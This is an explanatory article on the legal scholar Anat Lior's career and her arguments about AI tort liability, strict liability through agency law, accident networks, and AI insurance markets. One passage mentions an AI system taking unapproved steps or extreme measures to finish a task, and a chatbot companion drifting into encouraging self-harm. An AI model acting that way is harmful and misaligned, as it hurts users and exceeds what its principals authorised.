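# Anat Lior: Career and Writings on AI Liability and Insurance

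## How did Anat Lior come to study AI liability?

Anat Lior is a legal scholar who studies who should pay when an artificial intelligence system harms someone, and how insurance can help cover the cost. She trained in Israel, received her doctorate from Yale Law School in 2021 and joined the law school of Drexel University in Philadelphia in 2023. In *Innovating Liability*, Lior (2023) considers both physical and intangible harms, such as a chess robot breaking a child's finger and excessive breaches of privacy.

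### The law she works with

Her field is based on tort law, the part of civil law that decides when someone who causes harm must compensate the person harmed. For example, a driver might fail to stop at a junction and hit a cyclist, who breaks a leg and loses two months' pay. The driver may not have committed a crime, but tort law determines whether the cyclist gets money for his hospital bill and lost wages, and from whom.

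Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. If the driver was reading a message on her phone, the cyclist has a good case, since a careful driver would have seen him. If she was driving slowly with her eyes on the road and skidded on oil that nobody could have noticed, he probably has no case and bears the loss himself. Strict liability is liability for harm regardless of how careful the defendant was. Under a strict rule the driver pays for the leg in both versions of the story. (American courts do not generally treat everyday driving this way. They keep strict liability for a short list of activities, such as blasting with explosives.)

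Suppose instead that the brakes failed. The cyclist can sue the company that built the car under products liability, the rules that hold makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products. He has to show that the brakes were defective and that the defect caused the crash, which may mean hiring an engineer.

Liability insurance pays the compensation its holder owes to others, within stated limits and exclusions. If a driver owes someone compensation, her insurer pays up to the limit and she owes the rest. If her policy excludes paid delivery work and she was dropping off parcels, the insurer may pay nothing. Even a perfect legal claim is worth very little if the driver has neither cover nor savings, which is one reason a scholar of torts might end up writing about insurance. In *E/Insuring the AI Age*, Lior (2025) describes insurance as a way to support innovation while making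 sure that the unavoidable victims of that innovation get compensation.

All of this is harder to apply when software drives the car. There is no driver whose attention a court could examine. The cyclist may also struggle to prove a defect in a program whose own makers cannot explain why it turned left. Lawyers call this the "black-box" issue, and Lior (2023) raised it near the start of *Insuring AI*, a set of slides for a seminar of actuaries.

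### Israel, 2010–2017

Most of the dates below come from Lior's curriculum vitae (2024). In 2010 she entered Reichman University in Herzliya, then called the Interdisciplinary Center (IDC). She studied for a law degree (LLB) and a bachelor's degree in business administration together, specialised in international commercial law, and finished in 2014, third in a class of 115.

For the last two of those years she also worked at Amdocs, a company that makes software for telecommunications firms. She wrote and supported code in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), the language people use to automate Excel and other Microsoft Office programs. This work was very different from machine learning, so it has limited relevance to her later research, but it did give her professional programming experience before she wrote about accidents caused by software.

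Lior then interned in the commercial law department of Matry, Meiri & Co., a firm in Ramat Gan, in 2014–2015. There she drafted contracts and advised companies on their dealings with the state's corporate regulator. She joined the Israeli bar in 2015 and went straight back to university.

She studied for her first master's degree in law (LLM), also at Reichman, from 2015 to 2016 and came first in a class of 30. Her thesis, supervised by the constitutional law scholars Amnon Rubinstein and Adam Shinar, was on whether laws against cyberbullying can coexist with freedom of speech. As an undergraduate, she had already called on Israeli legislators to pay attention to cyberbullying, in a blog post published in November 2013. In March 2017 she spoke before a committee on free speech and incitement led by Edna Arbel, a former Supreme Court judge. She published two Hebrew articles on cyberbullying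 as late as 2020, and the title of one asks whether there is a constitutional right to bully.

Her cyberbullying work somewhat resembles her later work, in that a new technology hurts people and lawmakers must decide whether existing rules are adequate. But the cyberbullying work belongs to constitutional law and concerns how far the state may restrict speech, not who should compensate the victim or where the money should come from.

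From 2015 to 2017 she worked at the university as a research assistant to Aharon Barak, a former chief justice of Israel's Supreme Court, on Israeli and comparative constitutional law, remedies and freedom of speech. From 2012 to 2017 she also assisted Lior Zemer, a professor of intellectual property who later became the law school's dean. She studied the effect of European law on Israeli law for him, and how different countries' constitutions treat intellectual property. Before she left for the United States, she was also a teaching assistant in eight courses, none of them in torts or insurance. They included constitutional, criminal, administrative and family law.

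### Yale, 2017–2023

Lior came to Yale Law School in 2017 for a second LLM, which she completed in 2018. In the same year she became a resident fellow of the Information Society Project (ISP), a Yale centre for research on law and technology. Jack Balkin, the ISP's founder and director, became her doctoral supervisor. He holds Yale's Knight chair in constitutional law and the First Amendment, according to Stanford Law School's *Jack Balkin*.

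Lior turned to AI in that first year. In January 2018 she published her first short piece on the subject, a post about the problems of facial recognition, on the website of the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, where she was an editor. That spring she organised a reading group on law and artificial intelligence. By August 2019 she was writing about the subject of her best-known work, whether algorithms and robots are insurable, in a post for the cyber law programme at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

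It is harder to say why she moved from online speech to accidents, because her CV doesn't give her reasons. Balkin's field makes him a natural supervisor for someone with a thesis on online speech, and the ISP would have put her among people already working on new technology. AI liability also still had open questions for a doctoral student, as the subject was fairly new. Lior told the actuaries in 2023 that discussion of AI liability had taken off only from 2012, and that there had been little discussion of insuring AI as part of its governance. This explanation is inferred from her circumstances, which would fit other explanations too.

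From 2018 to 2021, Lior worked towards a JSD, or Doctor of the Science of Law, Yale's research doctorate for people who already hold law degrees. Under the current rules in Yale Law School's *Admissions, Expenses, and Financial Aid*, applicants need a Yale LLM, ordinarily no more than five years old, a dissertation proposal, and three committee members who have provisionally agreed to supervise or read the dissertation. Lior's dissertation connected liability for AI to legal fictions, insurance law and network theory (the study of systems as points joined by links), and it led her to the questions she has worked on since. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Anat Lior*, a biography from her postdoctoral years, the research also covered antitrust law.

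Several news items on Drexel University's page *Anat Lior, JSD* mistakenly credit her as "Anat Lior, JD". A JD is the first law degree most American lawyers earn, and Lior does not list one. Her CV and her Drexel research profile both list an LLB, two LLMs and a JSD. Students in Israel take law as a first degree, so her LLB served roughly the same purpose as an American's JD. She also did not need a JD to practise in New York, which admits some lawyers with foreign training, and she joined the bar there in 2022.

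During and just after her doctorate, Lior held two research assistantships in Europe. For the WZB Berlin Social Science Center (2018–2020), she drafted legal memos on artificial intelligence and social structures. For the European University Institute in Florence (2020–2022), she worked on a book about technology and the governance of citizens that focused on China's social credit system. Neither job involved accidents or compensation. She also stayed on at the ISP, as a postdoctoral resident fellow in 2021–2022 and an affiliated fellow in 2022–2023.

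Her last Yale post was outside the law school. In 2022–2023 she was a visiting scholar and lecturer at the Jackson School of Global Affairs, in its Schmidt Program on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technologies, and National Power. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt funded the programme. According to Schmidt Futures, their philanthropic organisation, the couple set it up in December 2021 to encourage the study of AI across disciplines. Ted Wittenstein, who oversees it, said in an interview for The Politic's *Global Challenges, Global Solutions* that he wanted policy students to become technically fluent and technical students to see why their research matters to global affairs.

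Lior's research there covered AI in tort, insurance, antitrust and national security law. She also ran an AI workshop through the academic year and, in February 2023, a webinar with the US Patent and Trademark Office on AI systems as inventors. That April she took part in an online meeting of the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states. Its committee on automated technology wanted to know whether it was politically feasible for the United States to adopt "no-fault" insurance, which pays victims without requiring them to prove that anyone was to blame.

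She had been teaching at Yale since 2018, at first mostly in subjects outside her research. As a teaching fellow she taught elementary modern Hebrew until 2021, and she led seminars on legal topics for the Yale Young Global Scholars summer programme. She also assisted in a course on intelligence and espionage in American foreign policy in 2020, and in a computer science department course on computer science and law in 2019 and 2021.

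In spring 2023, by then a lecturer, Lior taught her own course, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy: A Comparative View*, and taught *Technology, Power, and Security: Political Challenges of the Computer Age* with the computer scientist Joan Feigenbaum. The syllabus for a later run of the joint course (Feigenbaum and Lima Monteiro, 2025, *CPSC 310*) covers online disinformation, privacy against lawful surveillance, AI regulation, net neutrality and digital copyright. Students needed an earlier computer science course to enrol, and their homework could combine programming exercises with short essays. The 2023 version may have differed. Lior returned in April 2025 to give the guest lecture on AI insurance, and the assigned reading was two of her own articles.

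She moved to Drexel in autumn 2023. The slides from that June list her as an incoming associate professor, but her CV lists the post as assistant professor, the more junior rank.

### Copyright in works made during the Holocaust

Separately from her work on AI, Lior writes with Zemer, her former employer at Reichman, about who owns the drawings, music, diaries and letters that Jewish prisoners made in Nazi ghettos and concentration camps. In *Art and Copyright in Ghettos and Concentration Camps*, published in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, Zemer and Lior (2021) object that museums and libraries claim such works as their own, and that some archives keep them closed for fear of infringing copyright. They argue that international law should treat the works as "traditional knowledge" of Jewish culture. *Inhuman Copyright Scene* (Zemer and Lior, 2022), published in the *Utah Law Review*, opens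 with Dina Gottliebova Babbitt, whom Josef Mengele forced to paint portraits of Roma prisoners at Auschwitz. She died in 2009 without recovering them from the museum there. This article proposes leaving ownership with the artists and giving the public access through a public-interest defence on the British model and compulsory licences, which allow use of a work without its owner's consent. Zemer and Lior describe their inquiry as the first of its kind. That is a little strong, since Pessach and Shur-Ofry had already covered the subject in *Copyright and the Holocaust*, with ghetto archives and music from the camps among their examples.

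## What did her doctoral work say about who should pay when AI causes harm?

Lior's basic answer is that whoever controls an AI system should pay for the harm it does, even if they were careful. In articles she published between 2020 and 2022, she argued for this by comparing AI to an employee and by mapping accidents as networks. The title of her dissertation names legal fictions (things lawyers treat as true because they are useful, such as the idea that a company is a person), network theory and insurance law alongside AI liability. Insurance helps make sure that there is money to pay for the harm.

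### The rival analogies

Judges facing a new technology tend to compare it to something familiar and apply the existing rules for that thing. Courts have treated the internet as a highway in some cases and as a place in others. In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) asks which comparison suits an AI system that injures someone. She uses the philosopher John Rawls's method of "reflective equilibrium", in which one tests a general principle against particular cases, adjusts whichever fits badly, and repeats the process. She admits that every analogy has flaws and that people's attitudes influence the analogies they propose.

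The most obvious comparison for AI is to a product. The victim would then have to prove one of three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect means the item departed from its design, but Lior expects that most harmful AI will have run as its makers intended. A design defect means a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is very hard to show for a system nobody can explain. The third kind is a missing warning, which a company can easily avoid by attaching a long list of warnings. Lior still thinks a victim who can prove a defect should sue over it, and may add a claim under her rule.

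Animals are a closer analogy to AI in some ways, because they are unpredictable and their owners already face strict liability. A tiger's owner is strictly liable for harm that comes from its dangerous nature, while a dog's owner is strictly liable only if they had reason to know the dog was dangerous. Lior doesn't see how a court would decide which AI systems are like tigers and which are like dogs. She also points out that animals have needs of their own, whereas people build AI for a purpose.

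Comparing AI to a child leads to legal claims that its parents supervised it badly, but it is unclear who the parents would be. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson compared robots to slaves, since people own them and set their goals. Lior replies that "servant" serves the same legal purpose without invoking the history of slavery.

At the other extreme, a European Parliament report suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter. Lior thinks the idea is premature because AI depends so much on the people who design and run it, and she worries that giving AI obligations would lead to giving it rights.

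She also considers two industries that Congress has shielded from lawsuits. A 1986 law limits suits against vaccine makers and pays injured people from a fund. Lior objects that a fund compensates victims but gives manufacturers little reason to improve. A 1994 law bars most suits against makers of small planes once a plane is more than eighteen years old. This example is weaker because Lior describes the law as giving the makers eighteen years of immunity, and treats it as a grace period for a growing industry.

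### AI as an employee

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. Employees are one kind of agent. Lior prefers to compare AI to an agent, largely because she thinks the other comparisons are versions of this one. The dog's owner, the child's parent and the robot's operator are all in charge of something that can hurt a third person but can't pay for the harm. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay "judgment-proof", because a victim who wins in court will still collect nothing.

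She argues from agency law to strict liability through respondeat superior, the doctrine that an employer is liable for wrongs its employee commits within the scope of the job. The employer is liable even if it hired carefully and supervised well. One justification is that the employer chooses, trains and monitors its staff. Another is that it can usually afford to pay or buy insurance, which matters even more with AI because an AI has no money.

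If a courier drives off her route to see a friend and hits someone, her employer may owe nothing, because she was on what lawyers call a "frolic". Lior argues that AI has no equivalent because, unlike an employee, an AI system is at work from the moment someone switches it on until someone switches it off, so everything it does falls within the job. She repeated this argument in a 2024 post for the Oxford Law Blogs.

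She also argues on economic grounds that under negligence, a company that runs its robots carefully has no reason to run fewer of them, because it pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Strict liability would make the company pay for every accident, so it would have to consider whether each extra robot is worth it.

Lior's position conflicts directly with a comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law. Under that comment, a computer program cannot be an agent and is just an instrument of whoever uses it. Lior stresses that the comment describes programs "at present" and argues that the rule should change now that programs can do more.

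### Who counts as the principal

Lior regards deciding who counts as an AI system's boss as the most important difficulty with her analogy. An employee usually knows who her boss is, but an AI system may have an owner, an operator, a designer, a trainer and a programmer. Israel's agency statute focuses on the task and who sent the agent to do it, while American law focuses on the relationship and who can control the agent. Lior prefers the American test because AI usually provides a continuing service instead of performing a single task.

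Under that test, the principal is whoever is best able to monitor, supervise and guide the system. Lior wants courts to decide this case by case, and opposes legislation that would name the liable party in advance. She expects the principal to be the designer or manufacturer more often while a technology is new, and the owner or operator more often once it is widely used. If a hacker takes over the system, the hacker is the principal. But hackers are hard to find and operators can do little to stop them, so she would hold the designer, programmer or manufacturer liable.

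Sometimes several parties share control. Suppose a company uses a hiring algorithm that turns out to discriminate. If the company chose the criteria and acted on the results, Lior would treat it as the sole principal. If the developer built in the criteria, she sees a better case for holding both liable "jointly and severally", which means the victim can collect the whole sum from either of them.

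### A delivery robot hits a pedestrian

Suppose a supermarket leases a delivery robot from its manufacturer, plans its routes and watches it remotely. The robot swerves around a bin and knocks down a pedestrian. She breaks her wrist, and her medical bills and lost wages total $20,000.

Under negligence law, the injured woman has to show that someone was careless. The supermarket serviced the robot on time, and the employee watching it had less than a second to react. The manufacturer had tested it for thousands of hours. If the court finds that both companies took reasonable care, she gets nothing.

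Under products liability, she sues the manufacturer and hires an engineer to look for a defect. The robot matched its design and came with a warning about crowded pavements, so the engineer has to identify a safer design that would have prevented the swerve, without knowing why the robot swerved. She might win, but the engineer could cost more than the $20,000 she hopes to recover.

Under Lior's rule, the injured woman has to show that the robot injured her and that the supermarket controlled it. The supermarket then pays the $20,000, however careful it was. If the manufacturer knew about the swerving and failed to send out a fix, it is a principal too, because only the manufacturer could change the software. She can collect from either company and leave them to work out how to split the bill. Lior applies much the same reasoning to a shopping mall whose security robot runs over a small child.

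### Mapping the accident

Because her rule depends on working out who had control, Lior turned to network theory. *The AI Accident Network* (Lior, 2021) combines that theory with an older idea from the legal scholar George Fletcher, who argued that people should pay when they expose others to risks that the others do not impose in return. A supermarket with a fleet of robots, for example, endangers pedestrians who pose no comparable danger to it, whereas two drivers endanger each other about equally. Fletcher's approach lost out to that of Guido Calabresi, who would put the cost on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. Lior argues that Fletcher's idea can be revived in today's networked society, and that it supports strict liability for AI.

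She explains the method in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence and Tort Law*. The people, companies and AI systems involved in an accident are the nodes, and the relationships between them are the links. A "damage" link joins the AI system to the victim, and other links represent relationships such as ownership, training and programming. Whoever analyses the accident has to limit the network so that it includes the relevant parties without going on forever.

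The simplest way to measure a node is degree centrality, which divides the number of links the node has by the number it could have. Links can also be weighted by strength. The liable party is the human node with the most control over the AI system. The analyst judges that control from the type and weight of the link between the two.

The delivery accident might have five nodes: the robot, the pedestrian, the supermarket, the manufacturer and a firm that trained the software. The robot has links to all four others, so its centrality is 4/4. The manufacturer scores 3/4 because it has links to the robot, the supermarket and the software firm. The supermarket scores 2/4, with links to the robot and the manufacturer.

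Counting links therefore puts the robot first, although it can't pay, and the manufacturer second, although the supermarket was running the robot. To pick out the supermarket, the analyst has to weight its link heavily because it had control. But the map was supposed to reveal who had control, and Lior's explanation for the foundation has no formula for setting the weights. The map is probably most useful for making sure that a court doesn't overlook anyone. Lior writes that it would help under negligence too, so the case for strict liability has to come from Fletcher's argument about risk.

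Lior (2022), in *The 'Accident Network'*, applied network theory to proximate causation, the requirement that a harm be closely enough connected to what the defendant did. Network theorists can measure closeness by geodesic distance, the smallest number of links between two nodes. In the delivery example, distance alone would not distinguish between the supermarket, the manufacturer and the software firm, because all three are two links from the pedestrian.

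### Would strict liability favour large firms?

In *AI Strict Liability Vis-À-Vis AI Monopolization*, Lior (2021) rejects the argument that strict liability would let a few big companies dominate the AI industry. Some critics make this argument because a small company might go bankrupt after its first accident, or never enter the market, while a large one can afford to pay. Lior responds that large firms were already coming to dominate AI, and she finds no substantial connection between that and strict liability. She also thinks insurance could help small companies compete.

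Her first reason suggests that strict liability doesn't drive the concentration, though it could still make it worse. Her second depends on insurers selling policies that small firms can afford. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy about lawsuits over quotes made up by AI raises the possibility that companies won't be able to get liability insurance. The richest could then cover their own losses, but new competitors might not be able to. Geistfeld (2026) objects more broadly, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, that the standard case for strict business liability ignores how much such liability would raise the cost of compensating people through insurance.

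### Where the employee comparison is weakest

Lior argues that someone else should pay for the harm AI causes because software has no money. Intent is a harder problem for her argument, since on most views software has none. Employers usually don't pay for an employee's deliberate wrongs, such as punching a customer, unless the employer authorised the act, it arose naturally from the job, or the employee meant to serve the employer. Lior says all of these exceptions can apply to AI because it always acts for its principal's purposes.

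For the same reason, she isn't troubled that software can't owe loyalty as a human agent does. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes the duty of loyalty as putting the principal's interests ahead of the agent's own, and Lior thinks AI has no interests of its own. She worries more about "excessive loyalty", where a system takes extreme measures to finish its task. Gervais and Nay, whose work the law firm Jones Walker summarises, offer another solution to the problem of intent. Courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to companies, which have no minds.

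A bigger problem is that respondeat superior normally requires the employee to have done something wrong. If a human courier is riding carefully and a pedestrian steps out in front of him, neither he nor his employer is liable. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites the Restatement's rule that a principal is liable for an agent's "tortious conduct" within its authority. A robot has no legal duties to break, so it is hard to see how it could commit a tort. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) similarly observes that AI agents are not legal persons and that it may be hard to hold a founder who staffs a company with them vicariously liable for what they do.

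Lior replies that nobody needs to find the robot liable. Because it can't be, its principal is "primarily" liable instead of vicariously liable. This solves the technical problem but abandons much of the analogy. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) gives negligent hiring and negligent supervision as examples of an employer's primary liability. Both involve a failure by the employer, whereas Lior would make the principal pay even if nobody failed.

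A supermarket could therefore owe more for a robot than for a human courier who made the same swerve. A court could avoid this by asking whether the robot did as well as a reasonable person or a "reasonable computer". Lior opposes that standard, partly because she thinks courts would eventually hold people to it too.

She more or less concedes that the comparison is loose. AI systems are not real servants, she writes, and what matters is the strict liability that comes with treating them as such. She adds that strict liability would be the right rule even if readers reject the analogy. If so, respondeat superior mainly illustrates her view, and her case depends on her arguments about compensation and incentives. She hasn't dropped the analogy, though. By 2024, in *Holding AI Accountable*, she was asking whether existing tort doctrines are enough, but in August 2025 she was still arguing for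 agency law on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Lior, 2025).

Other scholars doubt that one rule can cover all AI. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, propose a range of approaches. Yavar Bathaee had earlier suggested reserving respondeat superior for AI that works autonomously in critical or risky settings. Lior answered that the line between those settings and others is unclear, and that opaque AI can impose risks on other people in both.

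Control is also more divided now than in most of her 2020 examples. One company may train a model and another may build it into a product, while a user gives it a goal and lets it choose the steps. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviews 21 peer-reviewed articles on governing such systems. Lior's 2020 article is the oldest of them, and the review cites it on the problem of determining who the principal is. Joint and several liability, her main answer to divided control, protects the victim but doesn't settle how the defendants should share the cost.

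Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, makes a similar objection to Lior's later work, where Lior argues that AI alignment failures are foreseeable as a class, even if nobody could have predicted the particular failure. Yao agrees that this helps to establish a duty of care, but says it doesn't settle how to divide fault. A California law, AB 316, fits Lior's view because it stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability just by arguing that the system acted autonomously, but it also leaves open who pays how much. Yao would have courts use logs of the interaction to find where the system departed from its job.

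Yao also thinks that AI can go on something like a frolic, when a system changes its own goals or takes unapproved steps without checking with the user. Yao's main example is a chatbot companion that gradually starts to encourage self-harm, although nobody told it to. It seems strained to call this part of the job just because a chatbot has no private life. Lior could often reach a similar result by naming the developer as the principal, since the developer is usually better placed than the user to prevent such behaviour. They would still disagree about a user who does count as a principal, because only Yao's approach would let that user argue that the system had left the job.

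## What does she think insurance can do about AI risk?

Lior thinks liability insurance can make accidents rarer as well as compensate victims, because an insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Her case is weakest for the largest risks, which insurers may refuse to cover.

### Insurers as private regulators

In *Insuring AI*, published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lior (2022) argues that scholars debating liability for AI had overlooked insurance as a way to regulate it. An insurer can charge risky companies more and refuse to cover the riskiest. It can set conditions for cover, such as having a doctor check an AI system's diagnoses, and refuse to pay if they aren't met. It can also exclude uses it considers too dangerous and advise customers on preventing accidents. In slides she showed to actuaries in 2023, Lior added that insurers can write private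 safety codes, support research and work with public regulators.

She thinks insurers can do some of this faster than courts. A court has to wait until someone sues, and it often tells companies to take "reasonable care" without specifying what that means. An insurer can set specific rules before anyone gets hurt and change them when the policy is renewed, usually every year.

*Insuring AI* opposes creating a special policy for AI. Most commercial AI does jobs that people or simpler machines already did, so Lior expects existing kinds of insurance to be extended to cover it. Her model is a 2018 British law that extended compulsory car insurance to self-driving cars. When a car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, or the owner does if the car is uninsured. Lior would extend compulsory schemes like this one to AI, but she wouldn't require every company that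 builds or uses AI to buy insurance. She expects most of them to buy it anyway because they fear lawsuits.

That fear depends on the liability rule. Lior writes that the article takes no position on which rule should apply to AI, yet in the same paragraph she calls strict liability the best way to give insurers influence over companies. Her two proposals support each other, since strict liability gives companies a reason to buy insurance and insurance gives victims someone who can pay.

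### Setting the premium

Suppose a company runs an AI system with a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million claim. The expected loss is 2% of $10 million, or $200,000 a year. An insurer that adds 25% for its costs and profit would charge $250,000. A safeguard that halves the chance of a claim would cut the expected loss to $100,000 and the premium to $125,000. The company would save money if the safeguard cost less than $125,000 a year.

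This works only if the insurer notices the safeguard and lowers the premium. If the premium is $250,000 with or without the safeguard and the policy covers the whole claim, the company has no financial reason to spend even $10,000 on safety. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

The insurer also has to know that the chance is 2%. Suppose it covers 50 similar companies for a year and receives no claims. If accidents are independent, the probability of this is about 61% when each company's true risk is 1%, 36% when it is 2%, and 8% when it is 5%. The insurer therefore learns very little from that year, although the expected loss per company ranges from $100,000 at 1% risk to $500,000 at 5%. If it charges $250,000 and the true risk is 5%, it pays out on average twice what it collects. If it charges enough to be safe, careful companies may go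 without insurance and leave it with the careless ones, a problem called adverse selection.

In *Innovating Liability*, Lior argues that insurers can start from what they know about humans doing the same job. A car insurer already has records of crashes by human drivers. It can charge high premiums at first and lower them as it learns how self-driving cars perform. The legal scholar Andrea Bertolini had warned that the old records may become useless once a robot takes over the work. Lior replies that people will mostly adopt AI where it is safer than what it replaces. But even if AI has fewer accidents on average, they may be of a different kind. Crash records from human drivers don't show the risk of a faulty software update that reaches every car at once.

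She gives several answers to the problem of moral hazard. Policies usually exclude deliberate and reckless harm, and insurers watch their customers because they make more money when there are fewer accidents. She also points out that money can't fully make up for an injury, so people have a reason to be careful even when they are insured. That last point is stronger for a driver, who could be hurt in a crash, than for a company whose robot injures someone else, and Lior acknowledges elsewhere in the article that this makes moral hazard harder to control in liability insurance.

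### Boilers, cars and cyberattacks

*Innovating Liability* places this argument in a longer history, which Lior calls a "virtuous cycle" of torts, technology and insurance. A new technology hurts people in new ways, courts respond with new liability rules, and companies buy insurance against that liability, which makes it safer to invest in the technology. Sometimes companies buy insurance before the courts have settled the rules.

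Her first example is fire insurance during the Industrial Revolution. Early factories held far more machinery and people in one place than the workshops insurers were used to, and at times the premiums on textile mills didn't cover the losses. Insurers raised their prices and began to influence how owners built their mills.

Steam boilers are her best example of insurers making a technology safer. Insurers estimated that boiler explosions killed more than 7,000 people in the United States between 1833 and 1907. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, gave its customers safety information. Boiler insurers also sent engineers to inspect boilers and collected statistics that let people compare designs. Lior cites the historian John Fabian Witt, who found that these measures sharply reduced explosions.

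Railways and streetcars created demand for liability insurance by injuring large numbers of strangers. Courts had long distrusted it because of moral hazard, but in 1886 the US Supreme Court allowed a carrier to benefit from insurance that its customer had bought, even if the carrier had been negligent. Massachusetts made car liability insurance compulsory in 1927, over insurers' objections, and insurers later promoted seat belts and airbags before the law required them. Lior also mentions satellite insurance, which now covers everything from assembly to harm in orbit.

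Lior admits that cyber insurance is the exception. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the drug maker Merck. Merck claimed under a general policy, and its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. Merck won the $1.4 billion dispute in court. Insurers have gradually moved such losses from general policies into separate cyber policies, but Lior cites research finding that cyber insurers often do little to make their customers safer. She blames cyberwar, insurers who entered the market without proper models of the risk, and attacks that can hit many companies at once. At least the last two problems could easily apply to AI.

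The history also doesn't show that new technologies need insurance. Lior herself says that a lack of insurance didn't prevent the steam engine, the airplane or the internet, in response to the objection that strict insurers might hold back innovation. Her response is reasonable, but it weakens her claim that insurance makes innovation possible. Her evidence better supports the more modest claim that insurers sometimes make a technology safer once it has arrived.

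### What she asks of regulators

Lior wants regulators to make sure that anyone who wishes to insure a new technology can do so. She suggests predicting whether insurers will sell cover or choose "flight" by asking whether they can make a profit, whether the law is likely to change against them, and whether one event could trigger many claims at once. Pollution insurance disappeared in the 1980s after a federal law made companies strictly liable for cleaning up old waste, with no limit on the cost. Strict liability can therefore drive insurers away as well as bring them customers, which complicates her recommendation of it for AI.

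Lior suggests that the government share insurers' losses from AI, as it does for terrorism under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Congress passed that law after insurers stopped covering terrorism following the attacks of September 11, 2001. Once insured losses from an attack reach $200 million, the government repays insurers 80% of what they pay above a deductible, and total payments stop at $100 billion a year. Lior also suggests guidance for insurers, similar to New York's framework for cyber insurance.

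She insists a limit on what insurers pay must not leave victims without compensation. In 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, California ran a red light and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Federal law limited damages for the whole accident to $200 million, although the judge thought the victims should have received at least $264 million. Lior says that whoever sets a limit should also decide who pays the rest, and that the government will probably be the one to pay.

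This proposal is in some tension with her argument that insurance is useful partly because insurers refuse to cover activities whose costs to society are too high. If so, a regulator who guarantees cover may be overruling a warning. The regulator would need to work out whether insurers are avoiding a technology because it is too dangerous or because they know too little about it.

The article also discusses quantum computing, which Lior expects to bring more powerful cyberattacks and surveillance. She predicts that insurers will try to cover it, with help from regulators.

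### Asking the industry

For *E/Insuring the AI Age*, published in the *Connecticut Insurance Law Journal* in 2025, Lior interviewed underwriters (who decide what an insurer will cover and at what price), brokers and companies that use AI. She wanted to know whether AI needs its own insurance policy, whether existing policies cover it well enough, and what legislators should do.

She found that most AI cover was "silent", meaning that the policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. *Insuring the AI age* (Lior and Madhok, 2025), a summary for the insurance broker WTW, sets out how twelve common policies might respond to an AI accident.

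| Policy | A loss it might cover | A gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A hacker uses AI to steal customer records | Loss of the company's own data |
| Technology errors and omissions | A trading algorithm loses clients' money | Injuries and physical damage |
| Employment practices | A hiring tool discriminates against older applicants | The cost of fixing the tool |
| Professional indemnity | A doctor relies on an AI tool and misdiagnoses a patient | AI working without supervision |
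| General liability | A robot injures a visitor | Purely financial losses |
| Workers' compensation | A robot injures a factory worker | Anyone who isn't an employee |
| Intellectual property | An AI-generated image infringes copyright | Deliberate infringement |
| Property | An AI failure causes an explosion | Downtime and lost data |
| Crime | A faked voice tricks staff into sending money | Low limits for this kind of fraud |
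| Directors and officers | Shareholders sue over a failed AI project | Fraud by the directors |
| Product liability | A self-driving car crashes | Doubt over whether AI is a "product" |
| Media liability | An AI-written article contains made-up quotes | Articles that no editor reviewed |

A company could hold several of these policies and still have no cover for a particular accident. Even so, brokers tended to reassure clients that their existing insurance was enough. The risk manager of a large retailer told Lior that the company hadn't bought any special AI insurance.

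Because underwriters had few past claims to work from, they compared AI to risks they knew and asked applicants how they supervised their systems. Some insurers were building databases of lawsuits and near misses. They generally preferred a person to oversee important decisions, partly because human error fits easily into existing policies. This preference may not always improve safety. Lior and Madhok mention the worry that the overseer becomes a "liability sponge", who takes the blame without being able to prevent the harm.

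The people she interviewed expected regulation, and especially large fines, to create a market for AI insurance. They wanted rules that encourage responsible AI without holding back innovation. Insurers expected ordinary policies, rather than separate AI policies, to cover AI risks eventually, once they had more data. Lior had made a similar argument in 2022.

The interviews are useful evidence of how the industry thinks, but they can't show whether insurers' conditions prevent accidents or how often insurers pay claims. Many of the people she interviewed sell or arrange insurance, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. Lior has worked with WTW on the research, and by 2026 she was a consultant to Relm Insurance, which sells AI policies.

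### The market in 2025 and 2026

In *Unveiling the Quasi-Regulatory Landscape*, Lior, Madhok and Calam (2025) surveyed the market and found several companies already selling AI cover. Munich Re, a German reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), had guaranteed the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, backed by reinsurers, offered warranties on AI models after examining their training data and testing. In 2024, Vouch began covering start-ups for AI errors, discrimination claims and regulatory investigations, and Relm announced three AI policies in January 2025.

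The AI insurance market is probably still small. In *The Evolving Landscape of AI Insurance*, Lior cites a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte that premiums worldwide will grow by 80% a year, reaching about $4.7 billion a year by 2032. That growth rate implies premiums of only about $77 million in 2025.

Other insurers have instead moved to exclude AI from their policies. According to Insure Your Agent's *Does my business insurance cover AI errors?*, from January 2026 the organisation that writes standard policy wording for American insurers offered them three optional AI exclusions for general liability policies. One removes generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) from coverage entirely. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for several other types of policy, which rules out any claim arising from anyone's use or development of AI.

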